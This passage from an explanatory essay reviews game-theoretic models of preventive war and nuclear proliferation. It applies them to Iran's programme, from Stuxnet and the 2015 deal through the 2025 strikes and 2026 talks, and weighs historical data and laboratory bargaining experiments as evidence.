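His explanation is that an energy programme makes a bomb easier to build but also creates obstacles. Foreign companies and inspectors visit the plants, and intelligence agencies know where to look. Most power reactors also depend on imported fuel and parts, so sanctions would hurt more. In the model's terms, civilian help raises both λ and the chance that A will notice a weapons programme. In 1983, when Iraq was already pursuing enrichment in secret, the CIA wrote that it could identify no Iraqi weapons programme and that Iraq's chances of building a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on getting a foreign reactor.

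Fuhrmann and Miller measure different things, which may explain part of their disagreement. A cooperation agreement may involve only sending students abroad, which builds skill but attracts less attention than a power station. But a government that already wants a bomb may also sign more agreements, in which case the agreements partly result from its intentions rather than cause them.

Miller's argument also depends on suppliers being willing to use their influence. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Washington research institute CNAS (2026) judges that the United States is becoming less able to use civilian nuclear sales in this way.

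### Condemn, strike or assist

If a supplier has already taken B most of the way to a bomb, A may have to decide how to respond. In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996), A is the United States. It can condemn B and continue to deny it technology in the hope that it will disarm, strike its programme, or help it keep its weapons safe, an option that the other models lack. A might help because a state cut off from foreign technology is more likely to build unsafe weapons, which might explode by accident or fall into the wrong hands.

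The best choice in their model depends on three things:

- **A's preferences.** A may be a purist about stopping the spread of weapons or a pragmatist about living with it.
- **B's type.** B may be large or small, friendly or hostile, and more or less willing to take risks.
- **How far B has got.** It may not yet have built a weapon, may have built one without deploying it, may be deploying its weapons, or may have finished doing so.

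For example, suppose A's expected harm from an unsafe arsenal is 3, and help with safety would reduce this to 1. Help is then worth 2 to A, and a pragmatist will give it if the burden of providing it is less than that. A purist may refuse because other states might conclude that they too would get help once they had built a bomb.

Bélanger (2018) writes that the United States was fairly lenient towards allies between the 1950s and the 1970s, but has since tried hard to prevent proliferation by both friends and enemies.

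Feaver and Niou treat a small enemy such as North Korea as a signalling game, in which each side tries to learn the other's type from its actions. The United States does not know how much risk North Korea will accept, and North Korea does not know whether the United States is the type that would attack. The game has more than one equilibrium. North Korea prefers one in which the United States never attacks, whatever its type, and the United States prefers one in which North Korea never deploys a weapon, whatever its type. Each side therefore has reason to appear tougher than it is. North Korea has since deployed nuclear weapons without an American attack, which is close to the outcome it preferred. This is not strong evidence for the model, because the model allows either result.

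After 2001 the United States quietly helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons and material. *Keep your enemies safer*, a study of how states share nuclear safety technology, finds that simple devices are easier to transfer than complex ones. Complex systems require scientists from both countries to work together closely enough to pass on tacit knowledge, and to trust each other not to use the contact to learn weapons secrets.

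## Iran's nuclear programme: deals, sabotage and limited strikes

In most of the models so far, A can either tolerate B's programme or fight a war that settles the dispute for good. Kenkel and Schram (2023) point out that governments in a crisis have many other choices, including sanctions, cyberattacks, drone strikes and help for an adversary's enemies. The United States and Israel have tried most of these against Iran, whose enrichment programme began with designs from the Khan network. The United States and five other powers negotiated limits on the programme in 2015. Israel and the United States bombed its facilities in June 2025 and began a longer war in February 2026. These two countries together correspond to A, though they have often disagreed about what to do.

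### Sabotage that looked like incompetence

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, caused centrifuges to fail at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed their speed and sent false readings to their operators, so the instruments showed nothing wrong. Around 2008, engineers at the plant noticed that too many centrifuges were failing. Up to 10 per cent might break in normal use, but the rate at Natanz may have been above 20 per cent. Computer security experts discovered the worm in 2010.

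The damage from the Stuxnet worm set Iran's programme back by less than a year. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, argue that this damage mattered less than the worm's effect on Iranian leaders, who fired scientists and began to doubt that the programme could succeed at all.

In the model that Vićić and colleagues build on this idea, B decides whether to give up its programme in return for an end to sanctions. It judges its chance of success from how the work is going. Sabotage leaves the true chance unchanged but makes it look smaller, by a factor of 1 + γ. B does not know whether A is capable of such sabotage and puts the chance that it is not at u. When A does sabotage the work, B gives up if its true chance of success is below

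S / [V × (u/(1 + γ) + 1 − u)],

where V is the value of the weapon to B and S is the cost of sanctions. Suppose that S is 0.3 times V and that sabotage halves B's apparent chance of success. Without sabotage, B gives up if its chance is below 0.30. With sabotage, the threshold rises to 0.55 if B is 90 per cent sure that A cannot do such a thing, and to 0.40 if B thinks it an even bet.

If B is certain that A can sabotage its programme, the threshold falls back to 0.30 and A gains nothing. A still cannot stop, because B now assumes that its own work is going twice as well as it looks. If A left the programme alone, B would give up only if its chance of success were below 0.15.

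Iran became more willing to negotiate while Stuxnet was active, and it was holding secret talks with the United States by late 2010. But sanctions also became much harsher over the next two years. By the time Iran signed its first agreement in 2013, it knew about the worm, and the effect should have worn off. Vićić and colleagues reply that the talks had gained momentum by then, but they accept that nobody can know what would have happened without the sabotage.

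### When a deal is possible

Bas and Coe set out a theory of such agreements in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018). Its first result is that A and B can make a deal to stop B's programme only if costly conflict would occur without one. To see why this might be so, suppose that work on the weapon costs B nothing, as in Bas and Coe's 2016 model, and that the weapon would shift 6 from A to B. If B has an even chance of success, it will not stop for less than 3, and A will not pay more than 3, so neither gains from a deal. But if the programme would lead to a conflict that costs each side 1, a deal saves 2 for them to share.

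In Spaniel (2019), as in his model of war exhaustion, B saves the expense of building the weapon if it accepts a deal. A can therefore use concessions to persuade B to give up the programme even if A would never attack. In Bas and Coe's theory, by contrast, concessions depend on the prospect of conflict.

Bas and Coe also find that deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when A believes that B is close to success. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal. A late deal depends on the threat of immediate conflict, yet it must be more generous to B. An example with invented numbers shows how this pattern could arise. Suppose the weapon is worth 10 to B, sanctions would reduce B's payoff by 0.4 and an attack would reduce it by 5. B can accept a deal and then cheat, hoping to finish the weapon before A responds.

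| Stage of the programme | Chance that B finishes before A responds | A's response | B's expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | Sanctions | 0.12 |
| Middle | 20% | Sanctions | 1.68 |
| Late | 40% | Attack | 1.00 |

B keeps a deal only if it is worth at least as much as cheating. If A is willing to offer as much as 1.5, it can get a deal early or late, but not in between, when B has too much to gain from cheating for sanctions to stop it and the danger is not yet near enough for A to attack. The late deal requires A to offer about eight times as much as the early one, even though B faces a much harsher penalty for breaking it.

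This difference in terms can prevent an early deal. If B expects a better offer later, it will refuse the early one and continue its programme. A would benefit from ruling out late offers in advance, but B has little reason to believe that A would stick to this, since A will prefer making an offer to fighting once B is close to a weapon.

### The 2015 agreement and the American withdrawal

Under the 2015 agreement, Iran gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and could not enrich above 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations. In return it got relief from sanctions. The agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, to twelve months (Quincy Institute, *Last Chance for America and Iran*, 2022).

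There is fairly good evidence that the alternative to sabotage and a deal was conflict. President Barack Obama told aides that if the sabotage failed, Israel might attack and start a regional war. When negotiators reached an interim agreement in November 2013, a Carnegie Endowment commentary argued that without the deal the United States and Israel would "edge toward a war with Iran".

The terms also look like those of a late deal. In 2005, before Iran had run a full cascade of centrifuges, European governments asked it to give up enrichment altogether. The 2015 agreement let it keep about 5,000 centrifuges running. Iran also insisted that it had a right to enrich, so its refusal of the first offer does not show that it was hoping for a better one. Bas and Coe published their theory three years after the agreement, so it did not forecast the deal.

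President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Bas and Coe's theory is mainly about how A can stop B from breaking a deal, but here A left. Spaniel's model of war exhaustion is closer, but in it A ends its concessions because it has become able to fight, whereas Trump thought sanctions would produce a stricter agreement. A model in which A's goals never change cannot represent a new president who rejects a predecessor's bargain. CNAS (2019) recommended closer consultation with Congress on future deals, so that states that restrain their programmes receive the benefits.

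Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. By 2022 its breakout time was down to a few days, and the revived agreement then under discussion would have lengthened it to only six to nine months. The Arms Control Association's *The Art of a New Iranian Nuclear Deal in 2025* explains that no agreement could take away what Iran had learned about running advanced centrifuges and enriching uranium almost to weapons grade. A would therefore get less from the old terms than it had in 2015.

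If Iran was close to a bomb in 2022, Bas and Coe's theory implies that either a late deal or an attack should have followed, but the talks failed and no attack came until 2025. However, breakout time measures only how long it would take to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and Iran would still have had to build the weapon. It may therefore have been in the middle stage, where Bas and Coe expect no deal. That would be consistent with the theory, but the theory is hard to test when observers disagree about how far a programme has got.

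Sabotage also resumed, but it had less effect on Iranian confidence than before. After a fire at Natanz in July 2020, Iran quickly blamed Israel. That November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons research. When Natanz lost power in April 2021, the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Israel would get its answer "in more nuclear advancements", and within days Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 per cent. Vićić and colleagues see Iran's response as support for their model, because Iran now expected sabotage and no longer blamed its own engineers.

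### Limited attacks in place of war

Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, studies low-level military operations that weaken a rising state. Schram finds that such "hassling" can avert a preventive war when that state's rise rules out a peaceful bargain, though many writers think these operations are dangerous because they can escalate.

The earlier example, in which the shift in power is certain, shows how a limited strike can replace war. A's chance of winning will fall by 0.15 next year, so peace is worth at most 14.3 to A, while war is worth 15. Suppose that a raid this year would reduce the fall to 0.10. Peace would then be worth up to 15.25, and A would prefer the raid to war if the raid itself lowered A's payoff by less than 0.25. B would also be better off than in a war, which would leave it with 3. After the raid, it could expect 0.25 per period from next year, worth 4.75 today.

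The example assumes that the raid weakens B permanently. If the raid only delays the shift, A has to keep repeating it, as in Debs and Monteiro's game with repeated attacks. While B is held back, A can keep at most 0.85 per period, compared with 0.75 from war. A raid is therefore a good substitute for war only if A loses no more than 0.10 by carrying it out when it delays the shift by one year, or about 0.45 when it delays the shift by five.

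*Hassling as Money Burning*, a related note, gives another reason why low-level conflict might prevent a larger war. If the hassling would continue even after such a war, winning would be worth less, so A has less reason to start one.

Limited attacks may also make B's intentions easier to judge. In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder let A respond to B's build-up with anything from inaction to full war. B can then show that its aims are modest by limiting its build-up. They conclude that preventive wars against states with no hostile intent should be rarer than others have argued. Iran was enriching uranium so close to weapons grade that its restraint was too doubtful to send such a signal.

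### How better means of attack can lead to war

*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) shows that cheap, precise weapons can make full war more likely, even though they seem to make it less necessary. This is because B takes the weapons into account when it decides how far to go.

In this model, B chooses the size of its rise in power, t, which is the amount by which its chance of winning will increase. A sees the choice and either goes to war at once or hassles B. Hassling by an amount h reduces the rise by h and costs A h²/F, where F measures how good A is at it. A's best choice is h = F/2, which is worth F/4 to A after paying for the operation. A therefore tolerates a rise of up to

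c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub> + F/4

before it prefers war. B knows part of what determines F, such as the aircraft that A has and the raids it has carried out. It does not know the rest, such as A's secret weapons or its willingness to use them.

In one of Schram's examples, B starts with an even chance of winning, and war reduces A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.4. A has a 20 per cent chance of being poor at hassling and is otherwise good at it. A then publicly improves its means of attack, which raises F from 0.5 to 0.6 if A is poor at hassling and from 0.7 to 1.3 if it is good.

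| | Before the improvement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise that a poor hassler tolerates | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| Largest rise that a good hassler tolerates | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| B's expected payoff from the smaller rise | 0.395 | 0.17 |
| B's expected payoff from the larger rise | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Chance of war | 0 | 20% |

Before the improvement, the two limits are close together, so B gains little by going beyond the first and chooses the smaller rise. Afterwards, a good hassler can undo so much of the smaller rise that B does better by aiming for the larger one and risking war with a poor hassler. A's new weapons lower its payoff from 0.45 to 0.40 if it is good at hassling and leave it at 0.40 if it is poor.

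Schram calls this emboldening. A public improvement can also hurt A without causing a war, because it makes A's response easier to predict. If A is good at hassling, it benefits when B holds back for fear of war. It loses some of that benefit if B can be fairly sure that A will do nothing worse than hassle.

However, improvements never hurt A in the model if B does not know about them or if they also make A better at fighting a full war. If A could destroy any programme with almost no loss to itself, B might not start one.

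Schram's main evidence comes from Iraq. In December 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days after Iraq had obstructed inspectors. Saddam later told his American interrogator that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike. Before the 2003 invasion, one of his advisers told him that the Americans would use air strikes "instead of sending troops". The adviser's remark is stronger evidence because it predates the war. It suggests that Iraq expected hassling, but it does not suggest that Iraq would have cooperated if it had expected an invasion.

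### From Osirak to Fordow

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, the French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, in a single raid. No war followed, partly because Iraq was already fighting Iran, and the raid at first looked like a clear success for hassling. But Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret, on a much larger scale, though it still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later. Foreign technicians and inspectors would have watched the reactor, and nobody knows how far Iraq would have got with it, so the raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder. In Schram's model, hassling only reduces B's rise, and B cannot respond by switching to a method that is harder for A to detect.

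The raid also publicly showed other governments what Israel could do. Syria built a reactor anyway, and Israel bombed it in 2007. According to Schram, Israel disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberweapon that Syria probably did not know about.

Iran's programme was much less vulnerable, with several sites, an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow and a large stock of enriched uranium that Iran could move. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold another round of talks. It struck nuclear plants, military bases, commanders and scientists. American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

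In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, A may attack such a state because A cannot be sure how close the state is to a bomb. In 2024 Israel had also badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and Iran's own air defences, which lowered the cost of war, c<sub>A</sub>. A fall in c<sub>A</sub> lowers the threshold for attack in all the models, so the strikes need not mean that Iran had suddenly moved closer to a bomb.

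Levy warns that a limited preventive strike can become an all-out war if the target fights back. Iran fired missiles at Israel, but the fighting ended after twelve days, as one would expect of hassling. The aftermath fits Schram's theory less well. Hassling is supposed to make a bargain possible, but Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, refused to stop enrichment and said that "what cannot be achieved by war cannot be achieved through politics". Vićić and colleagues contrast the strikes with Stuxnet, which did far less damage. Iran knew who had bombed its plants, so it had no reason to doubt its own scientists, and it started to rebuild deeper underground.

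### War and negotiation in 2026

The ceasefire lasted eight months. The United States and Israel cited Iran's nuclear programme when they went to war on 28 February 2026, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran’s enriched uranium re-emerges as point of contention in US talks* (2026). Inspectors had not seen the bombed sites since June 2025, so the two countries could not tell how much had survived. In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, each such period without information makes a potential attacker more willing to attack on suspicion.

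Another possible explanation is emboldening, in which Iran refused inspections and concessions because it expected, at worst, another short bombing campaign. Deciding between the two explanations would require evidence of the penalty Iranian leaders expected. The attackers may also have had aims that had little to do with uranium, and none of these models includes such aims.

War has not settled the dispute as it does in the models. *Обогащенный уран стал яблоком раздора* (2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, reports that after nearly eight months the two sides had no permanent ceasefire and the fighting had spread to Yemen. The war had also not revealed how much of Iran's enriched uranium was left.

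The United States and Iran reached an initial agreement in June 2026. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). A deal at this point is consistent with Bas and Coe's condition, since the alternative was certainly conflict. But both sides could easily reverse their concessions. The United States could withdraw the waivers, as it had withdrawn from the 2015 agreement, and Iran could enrich the diluted uranium again.

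The two sides also had not agreed on how to check compliance. The head of the IAEA said the deal gave inspectors access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant it (The Express Tribune, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Iran replied that normal inspections were "materially impracticable" while it was under attack (PressTV, *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026).

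The IAEA reported on 13 November that its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other site, and that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran justified restricting access by citing its security and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The strikes destroyed equipment, but they also gave Iran a reason to keep out the inspectors on whom any deal would depend. Schram's model leaves out this effect because it assumes that A always sees what B is doing.

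The bargaining since then has partly followed Bas and Coe's pattern. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reports that in October it was unclear whether the United States still insisted on zero enrichment. If it has dropped that demand, it is offering Iran better terms when Iran's programme is more advanced, as the theory predicts.

Iran has become less flexible about its enriched uranium. It shipped most of its stock to Russia in 2015, but in November 2026 the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council repeated that none would leave the country under any deal with the United States (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Iran could not easily reverse the concession of sending its uranium abroad, so it would have little protection if Washington abandoned another agreement. By 21 November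 the talks had stalled over the stockpile, and mediators could not rule out more fighting (webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026).

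## What data on nuclear programmes and laboratory games show

More than one model fits most of the episodes described so far, because a single episode does not show what a government would have done under other conditions. To try to address this problem, some researchers compare many nuclear programmes to see which ones other states attacked, and when. Others pay people to play the bargaining games, so that they can change one condition at a time.

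### Which programmes states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected data on every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They expected a state to find a rival's bomb more threatening if the two had been in a violent conflict before, if the rival's government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests conflicted. Their statistical results support this explanation.

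Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare, and most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen, starting with a British commando raid in 1942 on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr several times during the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear plants in the 1991 Gulf War. Other attacks were seriously planned but never carried out. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant. The Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India abandoned it at the last minute.

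These cases show the importance of past conflict. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Israel bombed its reactor. Algeria may also have wanted nuclear weapons, but it had never fought a major war with Israel, and Israel did not attack its plants. In the statistical analysis, the estimated effect of past violent conflict is 2.845, where zero would mean no effect. The standard error of 1.006 implies a 95 per cent range from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a register of replications, reports that a team obtained the same estimate in 2020 from the original data and code. This rules out a calculation error, but the team did not check whether the result holds under different assumptions.

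In all the models, A is less willing to attack the more harm it expects from war, but Fuhrmann and Kreps find that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deters states from attacking. Yet both mattered in Fuhrmann's case histories. The United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and Indian officials feared that "the international community would condemn us" for attacking Kahuta.

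This may be because the data cover serious consideration of attacks as well as actual attacks. A government that plans a raid but drops it as too dangerous still counts as having considered one. If an analysis groups such governments with those that attacked, the cost of war will seem unimportant even where it determined whether a government attacked.

### Whether the danger grows as a programme nears success

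Past wars and types of government help explain which programmes states attack, but they change too slowly to explain the timing. The United States and China were enemies throughout the 1950s, for example, but American officials drew up plans to attack China's programme only in 1963. In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, state A watches state B's programme and waits. An attack should become more likely when A thinks B is close to having the weapon.

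Bas and Coe tested this on 22 episodes. They began each episode when likely attackers started to watch the programme and ended it when the opportunity for a preventive attack had passed. To judge how close a programme seemed, they used American intelligence estimates compiled by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount. They counted a programme as nearing success if the earliest date in the analysts' most likely range was no more than four years away.

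Chicago Policy Review reports results for 219 cases, each probably one year of a programme. In peacetime, an attack occurred in about 6 per cent of cases when a programme seemed to be nearing success and in 1.9 per cent when it did not. States were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the first group. If each case is a year, a programme that seems close for four years has about a 22 per cent chance of being attacked in that time, compared with 7 per cent for one that seems far off. Most programmes that seem close therefore escape attack. This is consistent with the model, in which A tolerates some rivals however close they get.

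The evidence on attacks is weaker than the threefold difference suggests, because there were so few attacks. Four attacks in 63 cases and three in 156, for example, would give roughly the reported rates, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The evidence on serious consideration is stronger, but it depends on what historians have been able to find. Bas and Coe had to assume that the United States considered attacking Libya in 2003, and that the United States or Israel considered attacking Iran in 2003 and 2005, because the records are still secret. Their results hold without these assumptions, and also if the sample leaves out countries such as Australia, Brazil and South Korea, which perhaps no state would have thought worth attacking.

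A harder problem is deciding what the attacker believed. For several programmes, Bas and Coe had no American estimate from the time and relied on later histories. They assume that no potential attacker thought Iraq was nearing success before 1981, or Syria before 2007, because neither had finished building a suitable reactor. Israel's two best-known raids therefore count as attacks on programmes that were far from success. Coe's dissertation had used the same raids as examples of an attacker that discovers an advanced programme and strikes. The assumption works against the theory, so it did not produce the difference that Bas and Coe report, but it may misrepresent what Israeli leaders thought. After the 1981 raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein "would have produced his three, four, five bombs".

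An attacker might also want to strike before a reactor is finished, because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material. In that case, the attacker's timing depends on when an attack will become harder, which may be years before the weapon is ready. A measure based only on the weapon's expected completion date cannot detect this motive.

The four-year limit also matters, because the invasion of Iraq falls almost exactly on it. In October 2002, most American agencies gave 2007 as the earliest date by which Iraq could build a weapon on its own. That was five years after the estimate but only about four years after the invasion. Their forecast for an Iraq that bought the material abroad was much shorter and would put the invasion well inside the limit.

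Bas and Coe conclude, "contrary to previous studies", that a programme's progress and intelligence about that progress explain most of what happens between the two states. They disagree with Fuhrmann and Kreps partly because the two studies ask different questions. Hostility may determine which programmes a state would be willing to attack, and a programme's progress may determine when the state considers attacking. An analysis that omits either factor could overstate the other.

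Attacks on nuclear plants are rare, so Sobek, Foster and Robison study militarised conflict in general to get more cases. They find that a state is more likely to be attacked, especially over territory, the closer it gets to nuclear weapons, and that the risk drops sharply once it has them. One would expect this pattern if rivals hurry to settle disputes before power shifts. However, the risk does not fall below that of states that never sought the bomb. States that seek it may face more danger to begin with, and a growing threat could make them speed up their programmes, so danger may be a cause of their progress as well as a result.

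### Early and late deals

In their 2018 paper, Bas and Coe report that the historical record of agreements over nuclear programmes supports their theory, which predicts that deals are most likely early or late in a programme and that late deals have to be more generous. Libya and North Korea illustrate the pattern. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, before it had enriched any uranium. North Korea reached its 1994 agreement with the United States when the American defence secretary, William Perry, was "prepared to risk a war" to stop the North Korean programme.

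A comparison of early and late deals has a bias that a larger sample would not remove. A programme can reach a late stage only if its government did not make a deal earlier, and governments that refuse early deals may want the weapon more and so demand better terms at any stage. Late deals could therefore be more generous on average even if getting closer to a bomb did not improve a state's bargaining position. To separate the two explanations, one would need to compare offers made to the same government at different stages, while its leaders and their goals stayed the same.

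### The programmes that never began

The most serious difficulty with all these data is selection. If the threat of attack is credible enough, B will not start a programme, so the data will include neither a programme nor an attack.

In the two-period example of Debs and Monteiro's model, a rising state, B, can arm in secret, and A can attack to prevent it. If A detects half of all attempts to arm, then in 100 such pairs of states, about 71 of the rising states will start programmes, and A will attack 64 times, 13 of them by mistake. If A detects three quarters of attempts, no state will start a programme and A will never attack. The threat of attack deters every rising state in the second case, so none of them would appear in a dataset of nuclear programmes. A researcher who studied only existing programmes would conclude that the threat does not stop states from arming.

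Selection could also hide the effect of the size of the power shift. A's threat is most credible against a rival whose weapon would harm A the most, so such rivals may be the least likely to seek one. The programmes that do begin would then include unusually many that A does not much mind or that B expects to conceal.

The best evidence that threats work would therefore come from states that had reasons to want the bomb but never sought it. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, take a step towards collecting such evidence. For each state that might have sought nuclear weapons, they identify the adversaries it saw as independent and direct threats to its security, and treat these as the states most likely to consider a preventive attack. Because they start from the danger a state faced instead of its nuclear facilities, they can include states that never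 sought the bomb.

But a state may forgo nuclear weapons because it is too poor, because an ally protects it or because it sees no use for them. To show that fear of attack was the reason, one would need records of leaders who wanted the bomb but decided against it because they expected an attack. A government has little reason to publicise such a decision, since that would show that threats against it work.

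Mistaken suspicion causes a related problem. Bas and Coe added the 2003 invasion of Iraq to their list of preventive attacks, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme at the time. The case is in the data because American leaders suspected that Iraq had a programme and invaded. Cases in which a government suspected an innocent state and did nothing are much harder to find, so we cannot tell from the data how often false suspicion leads to war.

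### Tingley's experiment on the value of the future

Laboratory games avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who faces which conditions. Abbink writes in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, "Never are there two wars that differ only in one variable." In *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned subjects to the conditions that produce a commitment problem, so a player's character could not determine who faced it.

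Tingley tested Fearon's model of preventive war with student volunteers in 2009, in *The Dark Side of the Future*. Two anonymous players divided a prize worth 1 in each period. The player in B's role proposed a division, and the player in A's role accepted or rejected it. Rejection cost each of them 0.2 and led to a lottery, whose winner took the whole prize in every remaining period. A had a 0.7 chance of winning a lottery held in the first period and a 0.3 chance in any later one.

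The two versions of the game differed only in the probability of continuing after each period, which served as the discount factor. It was 0.7 in one version and 0.3 in the other, and 36 students played each. Players earned $1 per point plus $10 for showing up, and averaged $24 and $17 respectively for about an hour.

When the game is likely to continue, fighting in the first period is worth 0.7/0.3 − 0.2 = 2.13 to A. B can credibly offer at most the whole prize now and 0.24 per period later, which is worth 1.56, so A should always fight. When the game is likely to end soon, fighting is worth only 0.80. A should then accept any first offer of at least 0.73, and B should offer at least that much.

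Every student played a series of opponents and then repeated the series. In the second series, players in A's role rejected 63 per cent of first offers when the future was likely to continue and 51 per cent when it was not. The model's predictions were 100 per cent and zero. A difference of 12 percentage points or more in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. In the first series, the rejection rates were 54 and 55 per cent.

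Some of the fighting in the short game occurred because B offered too little, 0.63 on average in the second series instead of 0.73. The difference between the versions was much clearer among offers of 0.7 or more, which players rejected 61 per cent of the time in the long game and 35 per cent in the short one. Once they had some experience, players responded to the future roughly as the theory predicts, but about a third in the short game still turned down a good offer. Tingley notes that Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas had independently found, with a different model, that a longer future can lead to more conflict.

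A longer future makes A more anxious about being weak later in this game, whereas in many other games it makes people more cooperative because they can punish someone who cheats them.

### Commitment, communication and the cost of war

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran a larger set of experiments with 470 students in Nanjing. In their game, B offers A part of 10 tokens, and if A accepts, B makes an offer from another 10. If A fights at either stage, the winner takes all 20 tokens and each side pays a cost, 5 tokens in the basic version. A's chance of winning is 0.8 at the first stage and 0.3 at the second.

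Fighting at the first stage is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 to A. B can offer at most 10 at that stage and has no reason to offer anything at the second, so A should fight immediately. If A's chance of winning at the first stage is 0.7 instead, fighting then is worth 9, and an offer of 9 or 10 should prevent it. The table shows how often A fought at the first stage in each version.

| Version of the game | Predicted | All offers | When B offered all 10 tokens |
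|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 100% | 57% | 47% |
| Smaller shift (A's first chance is 0.7) | 0 | 41% | 25% |
| B must keep its promise about the second offer | 0 | 44% | – |
| Players can exchange messages first | 100% | 29% | 23% |
| Same partner in all 20 rounds | 100% | 37% | 33% |
| War costs each side 9 | 0 | 27% | 8% |
| War costs each side 1 | 100% | 72% | 65% |

Changes in the size of the shift, the cost of war and B's ability to commit all moved the rate of war in the direction the theory predicts. The cost of war had the largest effect. But people did not switch from certain war to certain peace when the conditions crossed the theory's threshold.

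The small stakes explain part of this. A token was worth about 3 US cents, so in the basic version A expected to gain only about 3 cents by fighting instead of accepting 10 tokens. A also had a one in five chance of losing the war and paying 5 tokens for nothing, so someone who disliked risk would accept. When war cost 1 token, fighting was worth 15 tokens. This made the incentive to fight five times as large, and A fought more often.

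Fairness seems to have mattered too. Some players fought at the second stage, where they could expect only 1 token, usually because B had offered them less than 10 in total. In the version in which war cost 9, A should have accepted 8 tokens, because fighting was worth only 7, but many players held out for 10. B soon learned to offer 10, and war almost disappeared in the later rounds.

In the basic version, B could announce what it planned to offer at the second stage without being bound by it. These announcements had no measurable effect on A, which suggests that the players understood why such a promise was worthless. When B had to keep its promise, A fought 32 per cent of the time if the two offers totalled at least 11 tokens and 60 per cent of the time if they did not. B's offers totalled less than 11 in 42 per cent of cases. Commitment therefore prevented fewer wars than it could have,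 because B often promised too little.

The rate of war fell to 29 per cent when players could exchange non-binding messages, and to 44 per cent when they could make a binding second offer. Many pairs settled on an equal division, either 10 tokens followed by none or 5 at each stage. In the models such messages have no effect, but in the laboratory enough players kept to a fair division to make them useful. Applying this result to governments is risky, because a student who keeps a promise gives up a few cents, while a government might give up territory.

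Quek's dissertation, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), examines both of Fearon's reasons for war between rational states. In the experiments reported in Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), a commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. This supports Powell's complaint that researchers had focused too much on private information, at least for disputes in which a shift in power is known to be coming.

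Critics usually object that such experiments pay little and use students as players. Defenders reply that the models depend on the relative size of the payoffs, not their absolute size. That is true of the models, but people may think differently when lives are at stake, and governments decide after long debate among many officials. The experiments are better evidence that people can recognise and respond to a commitment problem than of how often states will fight.

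### Predictions that still need a test

The evidence for the effect of the shift's nearness comes almost entirely from historical data, while the evidence for the effect of its size comes mainly from laboratory games. Historical data cannot easily fill the gap on size because they do not record how far a leader expected the chance of winning to fall, and past conflict or type of government is only a rough substitute. The games add little on nearness because the shift always comes at a known time, so players never have to judge whether it is near.

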